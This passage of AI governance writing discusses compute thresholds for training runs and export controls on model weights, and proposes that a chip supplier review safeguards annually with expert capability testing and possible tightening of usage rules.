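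Thresholds for training runs have a similar problem because regulators use them for two purposes. Belfield expects the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest models. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 rule's threshold for controlling model weights would have risen automatically as open models improved, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one that anyone can download. But a threshold meant to prevent a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, has to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let members of their proposed agreement change its thresholds, and would restrict research on better algorithms. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce and affect many scientists.

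A chip supplier could instead review the safeguards every year. Independent experts would estimate what a state could train with the chips allowed at each step, test comparable models for dangerous capabilities, and recommend new thresholds for notification and testing. The agreement could let the supplier tighten the rules on how developers use chips it has already delivered. The state should know before it accepts its first 2,000 chips that the rules may tighten even if its conduct never changes.
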